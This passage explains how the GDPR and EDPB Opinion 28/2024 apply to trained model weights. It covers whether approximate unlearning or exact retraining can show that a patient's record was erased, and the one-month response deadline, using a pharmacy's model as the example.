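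It is less obvious when weights themselves count as personal data. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, said that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. The model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data from the training set, or obtain it by questioning the model, using any means they are reasonably likely to use. Authorities decide this case by case. If a developer trained a model on data it had processed unlawfully, they can order corrective measures, which may include deleting the model.

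Approximate unlearning can make extraction less likely, but it doesn't by itself show that the company has complied. Article 5 requires the company to demonstrate compliance, and a good score on the usual forgetting tests is limited evidence because the model may still reveal the record in another language or after a little more training. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can try both, so the company needs stronger evidence for an open model than for one it keeps on its own servers. The record may also survive in training files, backups and the document store, which unlearning doesn't change.

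The Board's test also doesn't require a mathematical proof of removal. Approximate unlearning, supported by serious attempts to extract the record, might satisfy an authority in a particular case. With exact retraining, the company can make a much simpler argument about the weights, if it has found every copy of the record.

Article 12 of the GDPR normally gives a company one month to tell the person what it has done, with up to two more months for complex requests. The pharmacy can retrain its model in 20 minutes and spend the rest of the month checking the other copies. The Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025, so the pharmacy should check its current wording before replying to the patient.
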